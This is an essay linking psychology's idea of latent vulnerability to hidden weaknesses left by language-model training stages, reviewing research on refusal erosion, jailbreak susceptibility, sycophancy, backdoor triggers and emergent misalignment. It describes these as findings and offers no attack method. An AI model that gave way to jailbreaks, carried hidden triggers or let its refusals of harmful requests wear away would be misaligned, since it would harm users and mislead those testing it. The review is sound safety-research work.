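# Can early training data leave hidden vulnerabilities that surface only under later stress?

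## The question and the four claims inside it

Developmental psychopathology is the study of how psychological disorders arise over a lifetime. Researchers in the field argue that early adversity can leave a child outwardly well but more likely than other children to fall ill under later stress. McCrory, Gerin and Viding (2017), in *Childhood maltreatment, latent vulnerability and the shift to preventative psychiatry*, call this hidden risk latent vulnerability.

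Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train them in stages, with different data at each stage, and test them along the way. Some of the early data might leave a weakness that the tests miss and that appears only after something changes, such as when users type a different sort of prompt or a company trains the model further for its own purposes. Experiments can test whether this happens, but the question contains four claims that need different evidence, and people can easily mistake support for one for support for all.

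### How developers train a language model

A language model is a network with hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training means repeatedly feeding it text, comparing its output with the target output, and adjusting the weights to shrink the difference.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. The weights start random, and the network learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

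Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. The corpus is smaller and more carefully chosen, with more reasoning, code and instructions, and developers often use this stage to increase the amount of text the model can handle at once. The term has no settled meaning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically shorter than the former and longer than the latter.

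Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to example requests. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with a setting that controls how far the model can move from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The update then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Not every developer uses all three methods or keeps this order. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team began with reinforcement learning on five separate copies, one per domain, then merged the copies and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

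The stages use vastly different amounts of text. The K2-Horizon figures in the table come from that team's own report, and the figures for the other two models are compiled in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens, including long-context training | Post-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, 375 billion weights | 15.1 trillion | about 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (supervised fine-tuning only) |
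| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |

Post-training makes up between 0.3 and 2 percent of the tokens in these cases. The stage labels are loose, and K2-Horizon's supervised fine-tuning alone used more than twice as many tokens as all of Olmo 3's midtraining. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes another open model with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of midtraining. The stages differ less in duration than in tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days for the base version of the 32-billion-weight model and about 9 days for post-training, during which the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings.

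### Judging a model by its behaviour

At the end of a training stage, developers save the weights as a checkpoint, and the next stage starts from there. They decide whether a checkpoint is good enough mostly by testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes post-training as a loop in which developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets the desired specifications. Testing makes sense because users deal with the model's behaviour, and a benchmark costs little compared with a training run. Developers also can't yet understand a model's weights well enough to do without tests, and 15 trillion tokens of training data are too many for anyone to read.

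Developers treat two checkpoints as interchangeable when they score about the same after supervised fine-tuning, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. Some evidence from practice suggests that this is unsafe. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), which covers midtraining runs of 280 and 500 billion tokens, reports that base models' scores did not reliably predict their results after post-training. The team therefore tested models after short, fixed rounds of supervised fine-tuning.

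D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, had already given a general reason for such surprises. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. The test cannot distinguish between these models, so the developer ends up with a more or less arbitrary one. They trained models that differed only in incidental choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. The models scored alike on held-out data but performed differently on "stress tests", inputs designed to probe one aspect of behaviour. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

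### Latent vulnerability and later stress

McCrory and colleagues describe a marker of latent vulnerability as something present before any disorder begins, rather than a symptom of it. The disorder may never develop if the person meets no serious stress or has enough protection. The idea applies to language models with little change. A latent vulnerability in a model is a lasting effect of earlier training that ordinary tests do not show and that makes a failure more likely under some later stress.

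Ordinary tests are the ones a developer would run anyway at the end of a training stage, such as benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests. A weakness is "hidden" only relative to a particular set of tests, and it becomes an ordinary bug once that set includes a test that detects it.

Later stress is any later change that brings out the failure. The word has its engineering sense of a load on a structure, such as a lorry crossing a bridge with a cracked beam, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Two different kinds of change count as stress.

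One is a change of input. The weights stay the same, but the model receives inputs that differ from those in its training and tests. Researchers call this distribution shift; *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as p_train ≠ p_test, where p is the probability distribution of the data. It can happen without an attacker. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted real chatbot queries by date, type of user and place, then fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on another. On average, these models lost 73 percent of head-to-head comparisons, judged by a language model, against models fine-tuned on data that matched the test group. The change can also be as small as one phrase, as it can be with a backdoor, a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model so that it appears only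 when the input contains a specific feature, called the trigger.

The other kind of stress is further training, which changes the model's weights. Developers do this when they move a model to its next training stage, and customers do it when they fine-tune a finished model for a narrower job. Further training can also introduce a weakness. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example produces broad harmful behaviour, and later training on good examples may hide it from ordinary tests. So "earlier" and "later" are relative, and do not always mean pretraining and post-training.

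How a tester can find a weakness before release depends on which kind of stress exposes it. If a changed input does, the checkpoint already fails on some inputs that nobody has tried, and a tester with enough imagination or luck could find them. If it takes further training, the checkpoint itself may never produce a bad output, so the tester has to train a copy and test that.

### Four claims, and a made-up case

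Suppose a developer pretrains three copies of a model on the same corpus, apart from a few million tokens. In the first week, the first copy gets posts from an old forum full of bad first-aid advice, such as putting butter on burns. The second gets the same posts in the last week. The third gets harmless posts about gardening instead. The developer then post-trains all three in the same way.

The first claim in the question is that early data has a lasting effect, and the second is that this effect is hidden from ordinary tests. Suppose the first copy still recommends butter after post-training and the gardening copy does not. Then the first claim is true, but the second is false because any first-aid quiz will reveal the problem.

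Suppose instead that all the copies pass the quiz. Researchers look inside the networks and find that the first copy still links burns with butter, while the gardening copy does not, so the effect is lasting and hidden. They then try strange prompts and several rounds of fine-tuning, but the first copy never gives worse advice than the gardening copy. The third claim, that a later stress brings the effect out, is then false, and the trace is harmless. International adoptees can carry a similar trace of their birth language, which if anything gives them an advantage. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of neural speech models, recounts that adoptees can remember nothing of that language and perform like lifelong speakers of the new one, yet careful experiments still find traces of its sounds.

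Finally, a hospital fine-tunes all three copies on its appointment records. The first copy starts recommending butter and the gardening copy does not, so the first three claims hold. The fourth claim, that early exposure does more than the same exposure later, holds only if the first copy also does worse than the second, which saw the forum posts in its last week of training. If the second copy does just as badly or worse, the posts mattered, but seeing them early did not add to their effect.

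F(history, condition) is the failure rate for a given history and condition. The effect is hidden if F(early, no stress) ≈ F(none, no stress). Stress brings it out if F(early, stress) > F(none, stress), and early exposure matters more if F(early, stress) > F(late, stress). The first claim is the weakest of the four, since any persistent difference between the first copy and the gardening copy, in behaviour or inside the network, satisfies it. An experiment without a gardening copy cannot settle the third claim, because fine-tuning on appointment records might make any model worse at first aid. Testing the fourth claim requires the last-week copy.

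### What else can look like a latent vulnerability

A plain defect shows up on ordinary tests without added stress, so whether a flaw is plain or latent depends on what the tests contain. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. If the test photographs carry the same marks, the flaw is a latent vulnerability, because the network passes and the problem appears only with patients whose skin is unmarked. Including unmarked photographs in the test set would have exposed it as a plain defect.

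A model may also fail because its training never covered the situation. This probably explains most of the losses that Seegmiller and Preum measured, since a model fine-tuned on prompts from California has had too little training on prompts from Tokyo. A developer could distinguish such a gap from a latent vulnerability by removing the suspect data and retraining. This should reduce a latent vulnerability, but a gap will remain until someone adds the missing data.

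Forgetting is harder to separate because it also appears after further training. Training on new material routinely damages older abilities, so a drop after fine-tuning does not by itself show that anything was hidden. The evidence is stronger when two models perform equally well beforehand, differ only in their earlier data, and then forget at different rates. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They mixed some of the post-training data, texts about music, into pretraining. This made almost no difference to how well the models handled music right after post-training, but after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with the early exposure had kept more of the skill. Feng and colleagues call this benefit latent. It can be described as a hidden strength in the models with early exposure or a hidden weakness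 in those without it.

A weakness can also be lasting and hidden without coming from the data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took base models from 25 different pretraining corpora, with three runs per corpus that differed only in the random seed. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in a disguise. These rates correlated at 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same corpus, and 0.779 for models from different corpora. Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends mostly on randomness in its pretraining run and only a little on the corpus. The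 corpus had more influence on how often jailbreaks worked overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models, though with a wide margin of error.

Post-training can also introduce weaknesses. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines which questions a model gives in on when a user pushes back, and compares models produced from one base by different post-training routes. On moral verdicts, a model's own checkpoint after preference optimisation predicted its final pattern of giving in well, at 0.73 to 0.98 on the study's index. The best-matching model from another route reached 0.44 at most, and the base no more than 0.15. The base was a better predictor for models that went straight from it to reinforcement learning, at 0.33 to 0.94. These results are compatible with those of Chang and colleagues, who kept the post-training recipe the same within each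 comparison, whereas the sycophancy study varied the whole route. Together, the two results set a fairly demanding standard for blaming a weakness on early data. It requires several pretraining runs for each version of the corpus and the same post-training for all of them.

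## Predisposition and stress in psychology

For more than sixty years, psychologists have worked on the diathesis-stress model, in which an existing weakness and a later stress together produce a disorder. A diathesis is a predisposition, inherited or acquired, that raises the chance of disorder when stress occurs. Stress in this literature usually means events such as a bereavement, a divorce or the loss of a job. Psychologists can rarely compare two people who differ only in their early experience, because nobody can raise the same child twice.

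The American psychologist Paul Meehl applied the idea to schizophrenia in 1962. He proposed that some people inherit a subtle defect in how their nervous system integrates signals. Most of them would grow up slightly odd but well, and only a minority, who also had a harmful upbringing or other unfavorable traits, would fall ill. In 1977, Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring generalized the model by proposing that everybody has some degree of vulnerability. In their version, an episode of schizophrenia begins when life events cause more stress than a person can tolerate, and the vulnerability remains after the episode ends. Scott Monroe and Anne Simons, writing about depression in 1991, called for more precision about the predisposition, the stress and how the two combine.

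### How two causes can combine

In the additive form of the model, predisposition and stress each raise the risk by a fixed amount, regardless of the other. In the threshold form, the disorder appears only when their combined total passes a limit. In the interactive form, stress does more harm to predisposed people than to others.

Researchers usually test for the interactive form with a regression, an equation that predicts an outcome from several measurements at once. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Belsky and colleagues (2017), in *Distinguishing differential susceptibility, diathesis-stress and vantage sensitivity*, give the standard equation for genes and environments. With d for predisposition and s for stress, it becomes:

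y = β₀ + β₁d + β₂s + β₃ds + ε

Here y is the outcome, such as a symptom score, β₀ is its level when d and s are both zero, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. If d is 1 for predisposed people and 0 for everyone else, one more unit of stress raises the score by β₂ in people without the predisposition and by β₂ + β₃ in people with it. In the additive form, β₃ is zero. A "strong" version of the interactive form sets β₂ to zero, so that stress harms only the predisposed.

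The threshold form is hard to distinguish from the other two because it can look like either. Suppose that predisposition adds 3 to a person's load, stress adds 4, and illness begins above 6. The loads are additive, but neither cause alone makes anyone ill and both together make everyone ill, so a regression predicting who falls ill would find only an interaction.

The same difficulty arises with ordinary percentages. Suppose the risk of a disorder is 1 percent at baseline, 2 percent with the predisposition alone and 10 percent with stress alone. If risks add, people with both have a risk of 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 percent. Many studies of yes-or-no outcomes instead add effects on the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of falling ill divided by the chance of staying well. The baseline odds are 1 to 99. Predisposition multiplies them by about 2.02 and stress by 11, so people with both have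 odds of about 0.224, or a risk of about 18 percent.

If a study then finds that 18 percent of people with both fall ill, whether it has found an interaction depends on the scale:

| What adds up or multiplies | Predicted risk with both | What an observed 18 percent would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Risks add | 11 percent | An interaction, 7 points above the prediction |
| Loads add, and people's loads follow a bell curve | about 16 percent | A small interaction |
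| Log-odds add | about 18 percent | No interaction |
| Risks multiply | 20 percent | A small interaction in the opposite direction |

The data do not determine which scale to use. Someone planning a health service would care about the first row, because seven more people in every hundred fall ill than expected from the separate risks. Someone studying how the causes work has to justify a scale on other grounds. But if stress has no effect at all on one group and a clear effect on the other, no rescaling can make the two effects equal. Evidence for this strong version is therefore worth more than evidence that one slope is somewhat steeper than another.

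### Other accounts of the same pattern

The developmental psychologist Jay Belsky has argued that many supposedly vulnerable people are more responsive to both good and bad surroundings. This theory, called differential susceptibility, predicts that a responsive child will do worse than other children in a harsh home and better than them in a warm one. The diathesis-stress model predicts the same trouble in the harsh home but no advantage in the warm one.

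The regression can distinguish diathesis-stress from differential susceptibility. The gap between predisposed people and everyone else is β₁ + β₃s, which is zero when s = −β₁/β₃. In the diathesis-stress model, this crossing point is at the mildest end of the range, where both groups do equally well. In differential susceptibility, it is somewhere in the middle. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues fitted both versions to simulated data and compared them using a score that penalises extra parameters. This method generally identified the correct model with at least 500 people if the effect was moderate, or 250 if it was large. The sample also needs to include people from good environments as well as bad ones, because data on hardship alone can't easily distinguish a vulnerable child from a responsive one.

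Stress sensitisation is closer to the question about early training data, because early experience creates the predisposition. Constance Hammen and colleagues reported in 2000 that young women who had faced adversity in childhood became depressed after milder stress than other women did. Robert Post had proposed a related process, kindling, for recurrent mood disorders. The name comes from animal experiments in which repeated weak electrical stimulation of the brain eventually causes seizures, and later seizures occur without any stimulation. Post suggested that each episode of illness likewise makes the next one easier to provoke. This growing vulnerability is hardly hidden, because a doctor could notice each episode that adds to it.

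McCrory and Viding's theory of latent vulnerability also offers a reason for the early change. A child in a violent home may become very quick to notice threats, which helps there but causes problems later, at school or in a marriage. The theory is compatible with stress sensitisation, and it predicts that researchers will find the altered response before any disorder begins. This makes it easier to test than the general claim that some people have a diathesis, which fits almost any result.

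### A small push and a sudden change

None of these accounts explains why someone might cope with rising stress for a long time and then break down quickly. *Major depression as a complex dynamic system* (Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016) proposed that symptoms of depression cause one another and that the links between symptoms are stronger in vulnerable people. One night of bad sleep might exhaust a vulnerable person, while someone less vulnerable would need several in a row.

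The team took 14 symptoms from interviews with 8,973 twins and estimated how strongly each pair was linked. They then simulated a person as a network of 14 switches. At each step, symptom i is on with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(bᵢ − Aᵢ)), where Aᵢ = c Σⱼ WᵢⱼXⱼ + S

Xⱼ is 1 if symptom j was on at the previous step and 0 if it was off. Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between symptoms i and j, and bᵢ is the resistance of symptom i to switching on. S is stress, which acts equally on every symptom. The number c scales the strength of all the links, so it represents the diathesis. Cramer and colleagues compared weak, medium and strong networks, with c at 0.8, 1.1 and 2.0, while they slowly raised and lowered S.

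In the weak network, the number of symptoms rose and fell smoothly with stress. The strong network had almost no symptoms until stress (S) reached about 2, then jumped to all 14. The symptoms did not disappear when S returned to 2, but only when it fell to about −4. This lag is called hysteresis. So removing the problem that set off a depression may not be enough to end it.

Nothing in the formula multiplies stress by c. A unit of stress adds the same amount to the log-odds of every symptom in every network, and the jump happens because symptoms make one another more likely. So a system can be strongly interactive as a whole even when its parts are additive. A regression with a product term would describe such a system badly, because that term assumes that each further unit of stress does the same extra harm. Counting symptoms just before the jump would also be falsely reassuring. There was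 a different warning sign, however. As the jump approached, the network recovered more slowly from small disturbances, so its state at each step resembled the previous state more closely.

However, the strong network does not clearly show hidden weakness, because it soon entered a depressed state and never recovered even when the team ran it without added stress. The weak network had bursts of up to seven symptoms but recovered each time. Cramer and colleagues also derived the links from comparisons between thousands of people, but used them as causes within a single person. Their model shows that a small increase in stress can have a large effect under these assumptions, but not how often this happens in patients.

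### Children who left institutions

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project comes closer than any other study to an experiment on early deprivation in humans. In 2001, its researchers began work with 136 children in six Romanian institutions, who were 22 months old on average. They drew names from a hat to assign each child to a trained foster family or to the usual care. They also followed 72 children from the same city who had never lived in an institution. By ages 12 and 16, more than half of the usual-care group had also moved to some kind of family, which probably reduced the contrast between the groups.

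Some benefits of foster care lasted into adolescence. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports lower irritability in the foster-care group at 16, and Hedrih (2026), in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*, describes better everyday functioning in that group. These differences support the claim that early experience has a lasting effect, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes people more sensitive to later stress.

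*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* (Wade, Zeanah and colleagues, 2019) tested that directly. At age 12, the children reported which of up to 30 stressful events had happened to them or their families in the past year. At 16, caregivers and teachers rated the children's externalising problems, such as aggression, defiance and inattention. The analysis controlled for sex and for externalising problems at 12. Each extra event was associated with a score at 16 that was 0.18 higher in the usual-care group and 0.02 higher in the foster-care group, on a scale where 1 is roughly a standard deviation.

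The contrast was larger for events outside the child's control, such as a death in the family (0.32 against 0.05). Events that the children might have helped to bring about, such as trouble with the police, predicted nothing in either group. The distinction matters because a troubled child may help to bring about more stressful events, which would make stress partly a result of the predisposition. Wade and colleagues also tested that explanation and found only weak support for it.

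The result is suggestive, but less firm than the two slopes make it look. One slope differs reliably from zero and the other does not, but this doesn't show that the slopes differ reliably from each other. The published confidence intervals imply a p-value of roughly 0.12 for the difference between the slopes, and roughly 0.05 for uncontrollable events alone. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no true difference.) The paper's own interaction test, which used the share of life spent in institutions, gave p-values of 0.08 for all events and 0.01 for uncontrollable ones. Children who had never lived in an institution had a slope of 0.07, between the other two. The researchers assigned foster care at random but not the stressful events, so some other difference between stressed and unstressed children could explain part of the pattern.

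The children showed no sensitisation for internalising problems (anxiety and depression) or for a general measure of mental ill health, so institutional life did not make them more fragile in every respect.

The findings on age are mixed. Among the foster children, age at placement was nearly unrelated to externalising problems at 16, with a correlation of 0.02. Wade and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect of timing, and nearly all the children moved into foster care within a fairly narrow span of ages. Earlier work on the same children did find that the body's stress response recovered best in those placed before about age two. Animal studies give much clearer evidence of sensitive periods, which are stretches of development when an experience has an unusually strong or lasting effect.

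The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children who left similar institutions for families in Britain. The children were not randomly assigned, but the fall of the Ceaușescu regime largely decided when they could leave. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) compared 98 children who had spent more than six months in institutions with 67 who had spent less and with 52 adoptees from within the UK. The study assessed all three groups at ages 6, 11 and 15, and again between 22 and 25.

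At age 6, autism symptoms, inattention and overfriendliness with strangers were already more common in the group with longer deprivation, and they persisted into adulthood. Low IQ was also common in this group at 6, but by adulthood the group was no different from the others. Rates of emotional problems were practically identical across the groups at age 6, but by the early twenties the rate in the longer-deprived group was three to four times as high as in the others. About a fifth of the longer-deprived group had no significant problem at any assessment.

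Emotional problems that are absent at age 6 and common at 23 could reflect a latent vulnerability. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues raise that possibility, but also suggest that the problems may have developed from difficulties that were visible all along. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* supports the second explanation. It traces a path from neurodevelopmental problems at age 6 to unemployment and poor friendships in early adulthood, and from there to depression and anxiety. On this account, the harm was delayed but did not depend on a hidden sensitivity.

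In *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, Rizeq, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) then tested for this sensitivity directly, by asking whether stressful events at 15 predicted emotional problems in adulthood more strongly in the adoptees with longer deprivation. They found no sign of this for events outside the adolescents' control (p = 0.86) and only weak evidence for events partly within their control (p = 0.20). They did find a stronger link for trouble with other young people, such as bullying (p = 0.03). Each extra event of this kind was associated with about 1.3 more adult symptoms in the longer-deprived group and essentially none in the rest.

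That one positive result may be due to chance, since three separate tests for emotional problems have about a 14 percent chance of producing at least one result below 0.05 by luck. Only 128 of the original 170 people had adult data on emotional symptoms. Adoptees with longer deprivation also reported more trouble with their peers in the first place, so poor friendships could explain the finding almost as well as stress sensitisation. The null results are also inconclusive, because a sample this size could easily miss a moderate interaction.

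Neither study provides much evidence on whether early deprivation does more harm than the same deprivation later. Adoptees who left the institutions later had also been deprived for longer, and Sonuga-Barke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate timing from duration.

### Mice that met stress twice

Experimenters can assign both the early and the later stress to mice. In a 2017 study in *Science*, Catherine Peña and colleagues disrupted maternal care of male pups, then exposed some of them to social stress as adults. Mount Sinai's *Early Stress Exposure Confers Lifelong Vulnerability*, an account from the team's own institution, reports that all the mice behaved normally before the adult stress. Afterwards, those stressed between days 10 and 20 of life were more likely to show depression-like behaviour. The same treatment between days 2 and 12 did not have this effect.

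The weakness did not show in behavioural tests, but it could be detected in the brain. Early stress had changed the activity of hundreds of genes in the ventral tegmental area, a region involved in reward. It had also lowered the level of Otx2, a protein that controls other genes during development. Otx2 returned to normal by adulthood, but many of the changes it had set off remained. Suppressing Otx2 in young mice that had not been stressed also made them more sensitive to stress as adults, and raising it in stressed pups protected them. Changing it in adults altered their sensitivity only briefly. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation in children, because the experimenters could create and remove the vulnerability.

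The follow-up in females had more mixed results. In *Early life stress alters transcriptomic patterning across reward circuitry*, Peña, Smith and colleagues (2019) exposed adult females to a mild series of stresses that had no significant effect on mice with a normal upbringing. In a test where mice must overcome their caution to eat in an unfamiliar place, females that had experienced both early and adult stress took longer to start eating than those that had experienced only one, and the interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.004). Two other standard measures, preference for sugar water and time spent motionless while swimming, did not change. Early stress alone reduced grooming, so its effects were not completely hidden.

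The team then repeated three of the tests with new females. Early and adult stress again both affected feeding, but separately, and the results for grooming and the combined behaviour score did not recur. In females, the evidence that early and adult stress both matter was more consistent than the evidence that they multiply each other's effects.

Peña and colleagues also looked for "primed" genes, whose activity after both stresses differed from normal and from the level after either stress alone. They found primed genes in each of the three brain regions they examined, though males and females had almost none in common. Early stress alone had barely changed the activity of most primed genes. The search covered thousands of genes with a lenient statistical cut-off, so some probably met the criteria by chance.

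### The serotonin gene

The best-known human claim of this kind concerned the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. The gene comes in a short and a long version. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported on 847 young people from Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed since birth. Among those who had been through four or more stressful events in their early twenties, 33 percent of people with at least one short copy became depressed, compared with 17 percent of people with two long copies. This reported interaction between a specific diathesis and measured stress led to a large literature.

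Richard Border and colleagues returned to the question in 2019 with samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people. They tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often in connection with depression, including the serotonin transporter gene, using several definitions of depression and several kinds of stress. They found no clear evidence that any of the genes was linked to depression, alone or in combination with stress. As a set, the 18 were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes. The result removes the example that had done most to make the diathesis-stress model look established, but it does not refute the model, since early deprivation may still sensitise people even if one gene does not.

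Multiple testing explains much of how this could happen. A team that measures ten genetic variants and five kinds of environment can test 50 pairs. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues calculate that, at the usual 5 percent cut-off, the chance of at least one false positive is 92.3 percent, and many researchers neither correct for this nor report the pairs that showed no significant interaction. Each choice of scale adds another chance of finding an interaction.

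Real interactions are also harder to detect than simple effects. A researcher can measure the effect of stress by comparing two halves of the sample, but measuring an interaction requires comparing four quarters and taking the difference between two differences. With groups of equal size, this doubles the margin of error, so detecting an interaction as large as a given simple effect takes four times as many people. When small studies do find an interaction, it is often because chance has exaggerated it, and a repeat with the same number of people is then likely to fail.

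The Bucharest comparison of foster care and usual care included 95 children, the adoptee tests at most 128 people, and the first experiment with female mice about 50 animals. The mouse results deserve more confidence than their sample size alone would justify, because the experimenters controlled both stresses and, in the males, could also intervene on a mechanism. A convincing follow-up to the human results would specify one interaction and its scale in advance, then find it again in new people.

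## Differences that stay hidden until training continues

Developers can copy a checkpoint, train the copies on different text and then treat them all alike, which psychologists cannot do with people. Lu and colleagues did this to find out whether models that pass the same tests can still react differently to more training. They started from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, taken after 49 billion tokens of training. They made six branches and continued pretraining each one on a single kind of text for another 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of what came before. They call this last part of pretraining the final window.

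Two branches trained on web pages chosen by different filters, and one of them, the web branch, was the baseline. The others trained on mathematical web pages, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI models should behave, or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests and included unsafe draft answers with critiques and revisions.

All six branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterward, the web branch refused 89.5 percent of such requests and the safety branch refused 88.2 percent. The two also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability, so a developer would probably have treated them as interchangeable.

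The next stage was preference optimisation (DPO) on 60,000 pairs of answers, which rewarded helpfulness rather than safety. It made both branches refuse less often, but not to the same extent. Lu and colleagues call the loss refusal erosion. For a set of test prompts b and a branch c, it is

E_b(c) = R_b(c, after supervised fine-tuning) − R_b(c, after the next stage)

where R_b is the share of the prompts in b that the model refuses. Subtracting matters because a branch could end with a high refusal rate merely by starting with one. The table gives the erosion in percentage points on three collections of harmful requests.

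| Test prompts | Web branch | Safety branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web branch refused slightly more than the safety branch before DPO and about 7 points less afterwards. Because the order reversed, the interaction between branch and DPO does not depend on the scale used to measure refusal, unlike many interactions in psychology.

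The same gap appeared under reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues trained both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and rewarded only correct answers. Both reached about 59 percent accuracy, but the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's by only 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, the drops were 18.2 and 10.5 points. Since the two branches learned equally well, the safety branch did not keep more of its refusals simply by changing less. In one DPO run, the weights of both branches also moved almost exactly the same distance.

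A program counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared near the beginning. This method is crude, but a classifier based on the meaning of each answer agreed with it in 97 to 99 percent of cases and showed almost as large a gap.

However, a model that keeps its refusals is not necessarily safer. The same classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general ability.

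It is also unclear what in the text made the difference. The second web branch and the mathematics branch had no protection. The writing about how AI models should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but did not protect refusals consistently, so the safety branch was probably not just repeating phrases from its final window. The synthetic educational text gave partial protection, which nobody has explained, and after DPO that branch's refusal rate did not differ reliably from the safety branch's (p = 0.59).

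The results could partly reflect chance, because Lu and colleagues repeated the post-training three times per branch but ran each final window only once. Chang and colleagues' work on jailbreaks suggests that randomness in pretraining can matter a great deal, although the branches shared their first 49 billion tokens, which should remove much of that randomness. A second safety branch, which went through the safety text once instead of 2.3 times, gave similar results. So did a comparison on another open model, Pythia-1B, where the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch 10.5, though these two started almost five points apart. The six original branches were also closely but not perfectly matched. Their published F statistic of 3.3 after supervised fine-tuning implies a p-value of about 0.04 for differences in refusal before DPO.

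### Order and amount

Safety text protected refusals better when it came last than when it came first, which is evidence against early exposure mattering more than late exposure. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches, each on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens from the second web filter, but in opposite orders. Under DPO, the branch with safety text last lost about 21 points of refusal on average. The branch with safety text first lost about 36, no better than the original web branch.

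The effect lasted and stayed hidden until further training brought it out, but the later exposure mattered more. The final window is "early" only because it comes before post-training. The experiment also covers only the last billion tokens of a short pretraining run, so it cannot rule out that what a model learns in its first few billion tokens has a stronger effect.

The amount of text mattered too. When the team added the same 500 million tokens to later checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, the protection shrank:

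| Tokens before the final window | Window as a share of these | Protection, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02 percent | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099 percent | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125 percent | about 0.5 |

The middle figure varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 4.5 points) that the true value may be zero. Later checkpoints might also resist change for other reasons. The team therefore returned to the first checkpoint and shortened the window instead. The effect was still clear with 50 million tokens but almost absent with 5 million.

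A share of 1 percent is realistic. Midtraining added about 2.5 percent to the pretraining tokens of Olmo 3 and 40 percent to those of SmolLM3. If the effect depends on the share, ordinary midtraining is large enough to leave such differences. But Lu and colleagues tested only models with about a billion weights, and most of their results come from a checkpoint trained far less than a finished model.

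### How equal scores can hide a difference

Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern for skills. Models exposed early to music texts forgot less when fine-tuned on chemistry, but they had also seen more music text overall, which could explain the result.

A second experiment ruled out this explanation by training each model on the music texts exactly once, with some share of them in pretraining and the rest in post-training. Moving more of the texts into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training, but better at it after they were then trained on chemistry. A developer who chose between these models by their scores right after post-training would therefore pick one that forgets more. Feng and colleagues found similar benefits of early mixing with four combinations of music, chemistry and instruction data, and with models of 135 million and 1 billion weights.

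This does not contradict Lu and colleagues' order experiment. Feng and colleagues mixed the music texts into the pretraining corpus, so the models presumably kept training on them until pretraining ended. They use "early" to mean before post-training, not at the beginning of pretraining.

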